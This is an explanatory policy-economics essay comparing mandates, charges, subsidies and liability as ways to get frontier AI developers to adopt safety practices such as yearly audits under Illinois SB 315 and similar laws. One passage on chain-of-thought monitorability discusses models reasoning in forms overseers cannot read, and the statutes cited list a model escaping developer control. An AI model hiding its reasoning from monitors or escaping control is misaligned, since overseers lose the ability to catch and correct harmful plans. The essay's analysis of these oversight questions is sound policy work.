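# Mandates, liability and price incentives for AI safety practices whose benefits are uncertain

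## What are mandates, charges, subsidies and liability, and who pays under each?

Mandates, charges, subsidies and liability are the main legal tools a government can use to get companies to take more care than they otherwise would. A mandate is a legal duty to adopt a practice or reach a safety level, backed by a penalty. A charge makes a company pay for the harm or risk it creates. A subsidy pays a company for a safety practice, through a grant or tax relief. Charges and subsidies are both price incentives, which change what each option costs but leave the choice to the company. Liability is a duty to pay those harmed, which courts impose after the harm occurs.

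All four have long been used in pollution control, workplace safety and product safety. Their use on artificial intelligence is recent, and the AI safety statutes passed so far rely almost entirely on mandates. These statutes apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the preceding year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds.

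A safety practice can be almost anything that lowers the chance or severity of an accident, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or guarding its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The example from here on is a yearly independent audit. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires one, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A large developer must hire an outside firm every year to check whether it has complied with the act's safety rules, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor may see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and must assess the company's internal controls. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. The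 developer pays the fee but may not tie it to the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

### Private and external benefits

A developer might well buy such an audit even if no law required it. The audit may catch a weakness before thieves do, or reassure a bank that is considering the product. These gains to the developer are the private benefit of the practice. The external benefit is the protection from harm that the practice gives other people and that nobody pays the developer to provide.

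For frontier AI, the external part could be large. Both statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents they list include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Most people harmed in such an incident would have no contract with the developer and no say in how carefully it works. Both statutes also exclude a fall in share value from property damage, so investors' losses on their shares do not count toward the $1 billion.

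The following figures, which are invented and reused in later sections, illustrate the distinction. Suppose the audit costs a developer $10 million a year: $4 million for the auditor's work, $3 million for the developer's own staff and computing, and $3 million for delayed releases. The developer gains $6 million a year from fewer incidents and more customers. The audit also lowers by 0.1 percentage points the yearly chance of an accident that would cost other people $9 billion, so the external benefit averages $9 million a year.

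The audit is then worth doing, because its $15 million of benefits exceed its $10 million cost. But the developer will decline it, because its own share of the benefits is only $6 million. The minimum subsidy that would make voluntary adoption worthwhile is the $4 million difference. When the developer declines, the people exposed to the accident bear a risk that would have been cheaper to remove.

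### Resource costs and transfers

The $10 million in the example is a resource cost, which covers the labour and computing the practice uses and the delay it causes, whoever pays for them. An engineer who spends a month answering an auditor's questions cannot spend that month on other work, even if the state reimburses her salary. A transfer moves money from one party to another without using up resources. If the state gives the developer $4 million towards the audit, that money moves from taxpayers to the developer, but the audit still takes the same number of hours.

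Real payments are often part resource cost and part transfer. The auditor's fee is a resource cost to the extent that it covers the auditor's work. If the auditor had charged $5 million for $4 million of work, the extra $1 million would have been a transfer from the developer to the auditor. Taxation also causes some loss beyond the sum transferred, because people and firms change what they do to avoid it. Economists call that loss the cost of public funds.

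Running the office that receives incident reports under the state laws takes staff time, which is a resource cost. The Illinois General Assembly required each large frontier developer to pay a pro rata share of the cost of administering the act, and New York has a similar rule. These assessments shift the cost from taxpayers to developers without reducing it. Fines are transfers too, and in Illinois the money goes into a fund held by the Attorney General.

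### The audit under each instrument

Under a mandate, the legislature requires the audit. The developer pays the $10 million and gets a private benefit of $6 million, so it ends up $4 million worse off, though it may recover part of that by charging its customers more. It pays every year, before any harm occurs and even if none would have occurred.

The strength of a mandate depends partly on its penalty. A developer that skips the Illinois audit faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the invented figures, skipping the audit would save the developer $4 million a year, so a company that considered only money would pay the fine, and the mandate would work like a fairly low charge. This conclusion depends heavily on the invented cost of the audit, and a real audit may be much cheaper. Developers also have reasons to comply besides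 the fine, such as avoiding the publicity of a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

With a charge, the government sets a price and the developer decides whether to pay it or take the precaution. Suppose the state bills every unaudited developer $9 million a year for the extra risk it creates. The developer in the example would hire the auditor, because its net cost of $4 million is less than the charge. If an audit would disrupt another developer's releases so badly that its net cost was $14 million, that developer would pay the charge instead. The charge is due before any accident, so an official has to estimate the risk in advance. A charge on actual harm would avoid that estimate, but the developer would pay it only after the damage. Unlike these charges, the pro rata assessments in Illinois and New York give a developer no reason to take more care, because its share does not fall when it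 becomes safer.

A subsidy also leaves the decision with the developer, but the taxpayer contributes to the cost. A subsidy of a little over $4 million is enough for the developer to agree to the audit, again before any harm occurs. Tax relief of the same value has the same effect if the company owes enough tax to use it. This condition matters for the proposals to give AI safety work a tax credit.

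Liability influences a developer through the damages it expects to pay in court. No one requires the audit, and the developer pays for it upfront. If the $9 billion accident occurs and the victims sue and win, the developer pays them too. For a developer that expects to pay in full, the audit lowers expected damages by $9 million a year, which again exceeds the net cost of $4 million. Liability is weaker when the developer cannot pay in full. A company worth $2 billion cannot pay $9 billion, and lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof.

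A developer owes a penalty to the state for breaking a rule, even if nobody was harmed, while liability requires it to compensate the people it harmed. The new state laws rely almost entirely on penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York both expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations of their acts. California reserves civil penalties to its Attorney General without an equally explicit bar, and separately lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. An injured person in Illinois therefore cannot sue over a missed audit itself. But the Illinois and New York acts preserve rights and remedies under existing law, so ordinary liability still applies alongside the mandate.

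### Methods, results and mixtures

A mandate can specify a method or a result. For example, a regulator could require a developer to hire an independent auditor every year on set terms, or to keep the yearly chance of someone stealing its model weights below one in a hundred. Specifying a result lets each developer find the cheapest way to achieve it, which is valuable when developers differ. But the regulator has to be able to measure the result, and for a rare catastrophe nobody can do that by counting past cases.

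The central duty in the state laws fits neither description neatly. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" or face the penalties above. The framework must cover topics including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic and the safeguards it then applies. The Illinois and New York acts prescribe the topics but set no acceptable level of risk, so the developer chooses its own thresholds, which the state then makes binding. If the developer materially weakens the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act, so a developer that follows a lax framework could receive a clean report. The external benefit of the audit therefore depends in part on how demanding the framework is.

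Governments can also combine instruments. Suppose Illinois kept its audit duty and paid each developer $4 million towards the audit. This policy would combine a mandate with a price incentive, because any subsidy is a price incentive, even if people called the whole policy a mandate. Developers would do the audit because of the duty and its penalty. The subsidy, which is what persuades developers under a voluntary scheme, would mainly determine how much of the cost taxpayers bear. Anyone estimating what mandates cost therefore has to separate the mandate from the subsidy. The right comparison for a pure subsidy or charge is a pure mandate, under which developers get no public money.

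Money spent alongside a mandate may pay for oversight rather than subsidise the regulated company. In November 2026 New York's governor opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report, puts the centre's backing at $55 million in donations and capital. This money does not reduce developers' own compliance costs.

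### Requirements for frontier developers as of December 2026

The European Union acted first, with its Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The act has applied to providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Fines can also be much larger than in the American states. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, while each state caps fines at a fixed sum in the low millions per violation.

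In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Its penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with no higher tier for repeat offenders. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

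A developer that operates in several states will have overlapping duties. The Illinois act allows it to comply by meeting a designated federal law instead, if that law also requires equivalent independent audits. No federal statute currently qualifies. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 includes an external auditor, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so it is not a mandate in the sense used here.

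| Rules | Effective | Main duties of the largest developers | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Documentation; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required by the act itself | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
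| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Registration; published framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for failure to file a disclosure statement |
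| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus the audit | Yearly, at the developer's expense | As in New York |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls; external auditor; board committee | Promised, with no legal duty | None |

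## If a required practice needs a subsidy, does the mandate cost more?

Governments sometimes require companies to adopt a practice and then help pay for it. Some people conclude from such cases that the mandate cost more than a price incentive would have, because it forced companies to do something that was not worth its cost. They reason that a company knows its own costs better than a legislature does. If it will not adopt a practice without $6 million of public money, adoption presumably costs it $6 million more than it gains. A mandate without the payment would impose the same loss, but legislators could ignore it because it would not appear in any public budget. They add that under a price incentive, a company with very high costs could decline the subsidy or pay the charge instead of adopting the practice.

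The argument is correct that a mandate can hide a real cost, but it wrongly compares the company's cost only with the company's own benefit, even though the practice is meant to protect other people.

### The same practice under three instruments

Developer A, whose figures are again invented, gains less from a safety practice than the developer in the earlier example. The practice still costs A $10 million a year in resources but brings it only $4 million of private benefit. It also prevents $12 million of expected harm to others.

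A would lose $6 million a year by adopting the practice without a subsidy, so its minimum subsidy is $6 million. For society as a whole, the practice brings $16 million of benefits at a cost of $10 million. The net gain is also $6 million, but only by coincidence. If the practice protected more people, the net gain would rise and the minimum subsidy would stay the same.

Under a mandate with a large enough penalty, A pays the $10 million itself and ends up $6 million worse off. Under a subsidy, taxpayers pay that $6 million and A breaks even. Under a full charge on harm, A would owe $12 million for every year in which it skipped the practice. A would rather lose $6 million than $12 million, so it adopts the practice and owes no charge. The practice takes the same work, computing and delay in all three cases, and it prevents the same harm.

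| Yearly gain or loss compared with no policy | Mandate | Minimum subsidy | Full charge on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | −$6M | $0 | −$6M |
| Taxpayers | $0 | −$6M | $0 |
| People protected from harm | +$12M | +$12M | +$12M |
| **Net gain before the cost of public funds** | **+$6M** | **+$6M** | **+$6M** |
| Loss from taxes that fund the subsidy, at 30 cents per dollar | $0 | −$1.8M | $0 |
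| **Net gain** | **+$6M** | **+$4.2M** | **+$6M** |

The table leaves out administrative costs, which arise under every instrument. It treats the subsidy as a transfer, in line with the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance for federal agencies. That guidance, *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), excludes transfers from net benefits. It also bases the evaluation of a programme on net benefits to society, which can differ greatly from what the government spends.

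The subsidy has one cost that a pure mandate avoids, the cost of public funds. If each dollar of tax causes a further 30 cents of loss, raising the $6 million adds $1.8 million to the cost of getting A to adopt the practice. In developer A's case, the mandate is therefore cheaper than the subsidy, the opposite of what the inference implies.

### The cost of public funds

The size of this loss depends on how strongly people react to a tax. Suppose a government raises income tax by an amount that would bring in $1 if nobody changed their behaviour. Some people then work less, and others move income into forms taxed at a lower rate. As a result, the government collects only 77 cents. Taxpayers are still about $1 worse off, so each dollar the government receives costs them about $1.30.

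Bastani (2024), in *The marginal value of public funds*, gives a formula for a proportional rise in the tax on labour income. The cost to taxpayers of each dollar raised is

1 / (1 − e × t / (1 − t)),

where t is the tax rate and e is the elasticity of taxable income. The elasticity measures how strongly people's taxable income responds to the share of each extra dollar that they keep. With a tax rate of 40% and an elasticity of 0.35, both chosen for illustration, the formula gives $1.30.

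Economists often assume a loss of 30 cents per dollar out of habit. Finkelstein and Hendren, in *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference*, mock colleagues who estimate a policy's effects painstakingly and then multiply its cost by a "smudge factor of 1.3". Their criticism has some basis, since Bastani (2023), in *The marginal cost of public funds*, found no scholarly consensus on how to define or measure this factor. In a later guide, he puts the factor that practitioners use between 1 and 1.5, a loss of up to 50 cents per dollar.

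The US government's guidance has changed too. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023) called 25 cents a reasonable estimate and let agencies add an analysis of public investments that multiplied public spending by 1.25. OMB's director revoked that version in April 2025 (Russell Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025) and brought back the 1992 version, which also recognises that taxes usually cause a net loss to society.

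The choice among these figures matters little for developer A. The loss is $1.5 million at 25 cents per dollar raised and $3 million at 50 cents, and it would cancel the $6 million net gain only if it reached a full dollar.

The way the government raises the money could matter more. In its 2023 guidance, OMB set the cost of public funds at zero for investments funded by user charges that function like market prices. Similarly, funding A's subsidy from a charge on the risks other developers create might cause no extra loss, because the charge would correct a price that was too low. Bastani also points out that governments accept the inefficiency of taxes partly to redistribute income. If a tax system already balances efficiency and redistribution as policymakers want, the distributional gain from a small tax rise offsets its efficiency cost. An estimated loss of 30 cents per dollar would then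 be too high.

A mandate can also affect tax revenue. Finkelstein and Hendren count all of a policy's effects on the government's budget, including tax receipts. If A pays 20% tax on its profits, the $6 million it loses under the mandate reduces its tax bill by $1.2 million. Replacing that revenue at 30 cents per dollar would cause a loss of $0.36 million. The table omits this cost of the mandate, but it is only a fifth of the $1.8 million loss from the subsidy.

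### Comparing the subsidy with the external benefit

Ignoring these smaller budget effects, a practice is worth requiring if its total benefits exceed its resource cost:

private benefit + external benefit > resource cost.

Subtracting the private benefit from both sides leaves the resource cost less the private benefit on the right, which is the minimum subsidy:

external benefit > minimum subsidy.

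If the government actually pays the subsidy, it also has to count the cost of public funds:

external benefit > minimum subsidy × (1 + cost of public funds per dollar).

For developer A, the external benefit of $12 million exceeds $6 million × 1.3, or $7.8 million, so the practice is worth adopting even with a subsidy. If the practice prevented only $7 million of harm, a mandate would bring a net gain of $1 million, but a subsidy would bring a net loss of $0.8 million.

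Suppose A could adopt a different practice, with the same cost and private benefit, that prevented only $2 million of harm. A would still need a subsidy of at least $6 million to adopt it, but adoption would make society $4 million worse off under a mandate and $5.8 million worse off under a subsidy. Because A needs the same subsidy for both practices, someone would have to estimate the harm each prevents to tell the wasteful one from the worthwhile one.

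Public-finance economists use an equivalent test based on the marginal value of public funds, which is the amount a policy's beneficiaries would pay for it divided by its net cost to the government. The people protected by A's practice would pay up to $12 million for a subsidy that costs $6 million. A only breaks even, so it adds nothing to the $12 million, and the ratio is 2. Bastani's rule is to go ahead if the ratio is higher than the cost to taxpayers of raising a dollar, which is 1.3 here.

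Finkelstein and Hendren stress that such a comparison also requires a judgement about who gains and who pays. Under a mandate, A's shareholders pay the $6 million, or its customers do if A can raise its prices. A government might reasonably prefer that to charging taxpayers, even if taxes caused no extra loss.

### Mandates as hidden taxes

People have long argued in debates over employee benefits, such as health insurance, that a mandate hides its cost. A 1988 article in a journal of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argued that a mandated benefit amounts to a tax on employment even if no agency collects the money. *Some Simple Economics of Mandated Benefits* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives an example. If insurance costs an employer 60 and the worker values it at 40, requiring it imposes a tax of 20 on the job. Firms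 hire fewer people in the short run, and in a competitive market wages eventually fall by 20.

The same arithmetic applies to developer A. The practice costs $10 million and A gains $4 million from it, so a mandate works like a $6 million tax on A's business. A might raise its prices or train fewer models as a result, and public spending figures would not include that burden. But the insurance example includes only the employer and the worker, so nothing offsets the loss of 20, whereas A's practice also prevents $12 million of harm to people who have no contract with A. Calling the mandate a hidden tax describes A's burden correctly but leaves out the benefit to those people.

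A price rise could be useful if A's product remained somewhat dangerous after A adopted the practice. Customers would buy less of the product, which would reduce the remaining risk. A subsidy would hold the price down and make taxpayers cover part of the cost of making the product safer.

A 1989 paper by the economist Lawrence Summers was more favourable to mandates. As Gruber (1994) summarises the argument, a government that funds a benefit publicly must raise revenue, which causes the loss described above. A mandate causes a smaller loss if employees value the benefit, because they will accept lower wages in exchange. If the worker in the example valued the insurance at the full 60, the hidden tax would be zero, but a government providing the insurance itself would still have to raise 60 in tax.

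For an AI developer, customers take the place of the worker. If A's customers would pay $1 million more for a product with the safety practice, the hidden tax and the minimum subsidy would each fall by $1 million. Summers's argument is weaker for practices that mainly protect strangers, because customers have little reason to pay for them. A mandate would then impose a larger hidden tax on A, although the practice might be just as valuable to society.

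### Why governments pay for practices they already require

A company that faces a large enough penalty will comply without a subsidy. So when a government both requires a practice and pays for it, the size of the payment depends on why it is paying.

A required practice may need a subsidy because the penalty for skipping it is too weak. Suppose A sees a 40% chance of a $10 million fine if it skips the practice, so its expected penalty is $4 million. If complying costs A $6 million more than its private benefit, a $2 million payment would persuade it to comply. If the government instead raised the expected penalty above $6 million, A would comply without any payment, and the practice would use the same resources.

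Under the Illinois maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, a developer like A that considered only money would need a subsidy of at least $5 million to comply the first time and $3 million thereafter, if each missed audit counted as one violation. These sums depend as much on the fines the legislature chose as on the cost of the practice. But stricter enforcement can add substantially to the cost of the mandate, because inspections and court cases use resources. A $2 million subsidy causes a tax loss of $0.6 million, so it may be the cheaper way to secure compliance if better enforcement would cost more than that.

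A developer may also threaten to leave, and the payment needed to keep it depends heavily on how much it values its location. Suppose A earns $5 million a year more by staying in its state than it would by moving, after allowing for the cost of the move. If a mandate costs A $6 million a year, A would gain $1 million a year by leaving, so a payment of that amount would keep it. If staying were instead worth $7 million a year more than moving, A would stay without a payment.

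For the threat to be credible, moving must also free A from the duty. If the law covers every developer that sells in the state, A would have to give up its customers there as well as its offices. A credible threat still matters, because A might operate elsewhere without the practice, and an accident with its models could harm people in the state it left.

Some companies lack the cash to comply. A new company might have to pay $10 million in January for benefits that arrive over several years, and banks might refuse to lend against those benefits. CCSI's *Investment Incentives* (2022), from a research centre at Columbia University, lists credit market failures and external benefits as separate reasons for subsidies. A loan may be enough to fix a cash shortage. Even with a loan, A would not adopt the practice voluntarily, since it would still lose $6 million overall, but the loan could enable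 it to obey a mandate.

Some evidence suggests that small firms struggle to get finance. Tax Justice Network (2015), which campaigns against corporate tax breaks, reported a survey in which American small-business leaders almost unanimously said that their members most needed access to capital, not tax breaks. The survey was not about AI, and cash is less likely to be the obstacle for the developers that Illinois requires to hire auditors. Their corporate groups each take in more than $500 million a year, so a $10 million practice would cost less than 2% of revenue.

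Political resistance is another reason to pay, since legislators may be unable to pass a mandate unless they compensate the companies it covers. The payment could be a token sum or A's full $6 million, depending on A's influence. Even the full payment may be sensible, because society gains $4.2 million a year from a subsidised mandate and nothing if the bill fails.

Finally, companies may exaggerate their costs. A knows how much staff time and delay the practice would involve, but officials do not. A could say that the practice costs $13 million and ask for $9 million when it needs only $6 million. If the government agreed, the extra $3 million would be a transfer to A, and raising that money would cause a further loss of $0.9 million. An enforceable mandate weakens A's position because A has to comply whether or not it gets the money.

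Local development subsidies suggest that large companies are good at obtaining public money. A 2015 study by Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, covered 4,200 awards in 14 American states. According to Tax Justice Network, large companies collected between 80% and 96% of the incentives. This is only weak evidence of bargaining power, since large companies also make many of the largest investments. It also does not show that they overstated their costs.

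### How rivals affect the cost

The calculations so far treat A's whole $10 million as a resource cost. Suppose instead that the practice uses $7 million of resources and that the other $3 million is profit A loses because rivals that skip the practice release their models sooner and attract some of A's customers. Most of that $3 million goes to the rivals, so for society it is mostly a transfer.

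If A adopts the practice alone, it still needs a $6 million subsidy. If a mandate also covers its rivals, they can no longer win customers by skipping the practice, so A avoids the $3 million loss. Its cost falls to $7 million and its minimum subsidy to $3 million. If a government used the $6 million figure from a voluntary scheme to estimate A's burden under a universal mandate, its estimate would be twice the actual burden.

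A subsidy for every developer could achieve the same result, but only if each developer expected the others to accept it. A payment of $3 million is enough for A only if its rivals adopt the practice too. A mandate removes this uncertainty as long as the government enforces it against everyone. A charge high enough to persuade every developer to adopt the practice would also remove it.

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a similar problem in AI. Advanced models often work through a task in a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written in ordinary language. Developers can monitor these steps and stop a model that appears to be planning something harmful. But models that reason in a form people cannot read might perform equally well at lower cost. Each developer might then abandon readable reasoning for fear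 that its rivals will do so first, even if everyone would be better off keeping it.

Delaney and colleagues call the developer's cost of keeping its models readable the "monitorability tax". They argue that the size of this tax relative to the benefit to society determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or governments need to act.

A rule that applied to every developer would remove only part of this cost. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform about as well as a larger model while being easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computing to produce its answers, and that resource cost would remain even if every rival bore it too. The overall cost is still uncertain. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the researchers behind the policy report asks for technical work on how much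 efficiency developers would give up.

The effect of a mandate also depends on which rivals it covers. If half of the $3 million goes to developers the law doesn't cover, a mandate removes only $1.5 million of A's cost, and the minimum subsidy falls to $4.5 million. The Illinois audit applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller companies and developers outside the state's reach could still attract customers by skipping it.

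Competition can affect the private benefit too. Some customers may choose A because its rivals are less careful, and a universal mandate would remove that advantage. If those customers account for $1 million of A's $4 million private benefit, A's minimum subsidy would rise from $3 million to $4 million.

Greater transparency could increase the private benefit. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish five indicators of how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, arguing that this could create reputational and coordination incentives to keep the reasoning readable. If better publicity brought A another $1 million of business, its minimum subsidy would fall by the same amount. But this works only if customers trust the disclosures, and current ones rely largely on developers' own evaluations, so the paper also recommends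 an audit across developers, with deeper access than public disclosures allow.

### When a large subsidy is evidence of a high cost

A government can learn something about a practice's cost from the subsidies that companies refuse. Suppose it makes a final offer of $20 million to any developer that adopts a voluntary practice, and a well-informed developer with enough cash declines. The refusal is good evidence that adoption would cost the developer more than $20 million, even after subtracting its private benefit, because a developer that was only pretending to have high costs would lose money by refusing. The evidence is weaker if the developer expects a better offer later, or if much of the cost is sales lost to rivals.

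If a developer under a mandate will comply only with a subsidy, its net cost of complying is roughly the expected penalty plus the smallest payment that secures compliance. If that payment is $2 million, the net cost is about $6 million when the expected penalty is $4 million, and about $52 million when the expected penalty is $50 million. The need for a subsidy is therefore much stronger evidence of a high cost when the developer already faces a large expected penalty, provided none of the other reasons for paying a subsidy applies.

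Suppose a government established in this way that A really needed a $60 million subsidy, with no effect from rivals. The minimum subsidy is the resource cost minus the private benefit, so the resource cost would be at least $60 million. To justify a mandate, the practice would have to prevent more than $60 million of harm a year. To justify a subsidy, it would have to prevent more than $78 million if each dollar of public funds costs society an extra 30 cents to raise. If it prevented only $12 million of harm, society would lose $48 million a year under a mandate.

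In that case the inference would be right about the mandate. If A faced a $12 million charge instead of the mandate, it would pay the charge and skip the practice, which would avoid the $48 million loss. A legislature that knew A's costs could avoid the same loss by not requiring the practice. This would be much harder if the legislature did not know the costs, or if it had to write one rule for developers with very different costs.

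## When does a mandate cost more than a price on harm?

A charge on harm lets each company compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under a mandate, the legislature makes a single comparison for all companies, so a mandate can cost more when those costs or harms differ between companies.

Suppose developer B's models are as risky as developer A's, but B would have to rebuild much of its software to adopt the same safety practice. Adoption would cost B $30 million a year, compared with $10 million for A. As with A, the practice would bring the developer $4 million a year in benefits and prevent $12 million a year in harm to others. These figures are also invented.

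If the legislature requires both developers to adopt the practice, society gains $6 million a year from A's adoption and loses $14 million from B's, because B spends $30 million to produce $16 million of benefits. The mandate therefore leaves society $8 million a year worse off than no policy.

Suppose the government instead charges each developer $12 million for every year in which it skips the practice. A adopts it, at a net cost of $6 million. B would lose $26 million by adopting it, so it pays the charge. That payment is a transfer, so society's net gain is the $6 million from A's adoption.

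Officials do not need to know either developer's costs to get this result, and their estimate of the harm can be rough. Any charge between $6 million and $26 million would lead A to adopt the practice and B to pay. If the charge were lower, neither developer would adopt it. If it were higher, B would also adopt it, which is the same wasteful result as under the mandate.

A mandate with a fine in that range could work just as well, since B could pay the fine. But paying a fine, unlike paying a charge, means having broken the law, so B might spend the $30 million to protect its reputation. Jacobsen (2012) modelled American carmakers this way in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*. In the late 1990s, the fine was $50 per vehicle for each mile per gallon by which a maker's fleet missed the standard. Some makers regularly paid it, but Ford, General Motors and Chrysler complied, and Jacobsen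 assumes they did so partly to avoid legal, political and reputational damage.

The cheaper policy also leaves some people less safe. Under the charge, people exposed to B's models still bear $12 million of expected harm a year, and B's payment goes to the government. A legislature might accept some extra cost to protect them, though preventing that harm would cost B a net $26 million.

The same reasoning applies to how far each company should take a safety measure, since most measures are a matter of degree. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, imagine a city that wants to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions. Requiring every factory to cut its own emissions by half can cost more than necessary. If one factory can remove another ton for $100 and a second needs $1,000, moving a ton of the reduction from the second to the first would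 save $900. Under a charge per ton, each factory cuts its emissions until removing one more ton would cost as much as the charge. The last ton then costs the same at every factory, so moving reductions between them can't save any more money. This holds even if companies pursue something other than maximum profit, such as growth, as long as they keep their costs down.

In one river pollution case that Baumol and Oates cite, a uniform charge would have achieved the same water quality as direct controls at about half the cost. *Environmental Economics*, a survey of the field by Cropper and Oates (1992), reports that detailed pollution mandates often cost several times the lowest possible amount. Most of the underlying studies compared actual rules with a calculated ideal, which real charges may not achieve.

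### Methods and results

Suppose B can instead prevent the same harm by running its models on isolated computers, for $13 million a year. B's private benefit is still $4 million, so society would gain $3 million a year if B did this.

A law that prescribes A's practice would still make B spend $30 million. If the law instead required each developer to reduce the expected harm by $12 million and let it choose how, B would isolate its computers. The gain would be $6 million from A and $3 million from B, or $9 million in total. A $12 million charge on the harm would have the same effect, because B's net cost of $9 million is lower than the charge.

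| Policy | Developer A | Developer B | Net gain to society per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate for A's practice | Adopts it: +$6M | Adopts it for $30M: −$14M | −$8M |
| $12M charge for skipping A's practice | Adopts it: +$6M | Pays: $0 | +$6M |
| Mandate for the result | Adopts it: +$6M | Uses its own method for $13M: +$3M | +$9M |
| $12M charge on the harm itself | Adopts it: +$6M | Uses its own method for $13M: +$3M | +$9M |

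The $17 million gap between the two mandates comes entirely from specifying the method, and the legislature can close it without putting a price on harm. A charge can also specify the method. If B owes $12 million whenever it skips A's practice, isolating its computers doesn't reduce the charge, so B has no reason to pay for isolation.

To enforce a rule about results, officials have to judge whether B's method is as protective as A's. A common compromise is to name a method but let a company use another if it can prove it is equally safe. If that proof cost B $2 million a year, the total gain would still be $7 million.

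The American frontier AI laws let developers write their own frameworks, so they impose the cost of a prescribed method mainly where they require a specific procedure, such as Illinois's yearly audit.

### The amount of risky activity

The figures so far are calculated as if the practice removed all the harm. Suppose A releases five models a year and each still causes $1 million of expected harm to others after A adopts the practice. One of the five is a minor product, worth $600,000 to A and its customers combined.

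Under the mandate, A releases the minor product because it has done everything the law requires, and society loses $400,000. If A had to pay for the remaining harm, the product would cost it another $1 million. A could not recover that sum from customers, so it would drop the product.

A mandate also reduces activity by making the business more expensive. But A pays for the practice and not for the harm that remains, so it will still release too many models. The legislature could limit the number of releases, but officials would then have to decide which models were worth releasing.

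### Improvement after compliance

After A drops the minor product, its other four models still cause $4 million of expected harm a year. If an engineer finds a fix that costs $1 million a year and halves this harm, society would gain $1 million a year from using it. Under the mandate, A has no financial reason to use it unless customers notice the difference. With a charge on the remaining harm, the fix would save A $2 million a year in payments, so A would use it.

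Cropper and Oates likewise argue that companies have more reason to develop better pollution controls when they must pay for the discharges that remain after treatment. A regulator can tighten a mandate when better methods appear, but a developer that expects this may hide a cheap improvement because disclosing it could lead to a stricter rule.

These advantages depend on charging A for the harm that remains after it adopts the practice. A flat $12 million charge for skipping the practice would drop to zero as soon as A complied. A would then have the same incentives to release and improve models as under the mandate.

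### Charges and subsidies

A subsidy and a charge can persuade a developer to adopt the same practice. In Cropper and Oates's example, a factory that receives 10 cents for each pound of sulphur it stops emitting has the same reason to cut its emissions as one that pays 10 cents for each pound it emits. But the subsidy makes the factory richer and the charge makes it poorer, which affects how many factories open and close.

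Suppose a new company, C, could earn $2 million a year before spending on safety. Its risks and the cost of the practice are the same as A's, so the practice would cost C $6 million more than its private benefit. C would lose $4 million a year under either a mandate or a $12 million charge, so it would stay out of the market. That is the right outcome if the business creates no value beyond C's profit, because the business is then worth less than the cost of making it safe.

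With a $6 million subsidy, C enters the market and keeps its $2 million profit. Society loses the $4 million, plus the same $1.8 million tax loss as with A's subsidy. If C's models are still somewhat dangerous with the practice, its entry also adds harm. Cropper and Oates note that a subsidy could increase total pollution in this way, even though each factory pollutes less.

Companies may create a problem to be paid for solving it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries that made a refrigerant called HCFC-22 could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the process creates as waste. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. The effect on total emissions is less clear, because the scheme's rules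 also left some real reductions without credit.

Subsidies also raise a question of fairness. Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, compare polluters who ask for public money to a robber who wants his victims to pay for him to give up crime. They concede that some requests have merit, such as one from a factory that was built far from any town but was later surrounded by houses.

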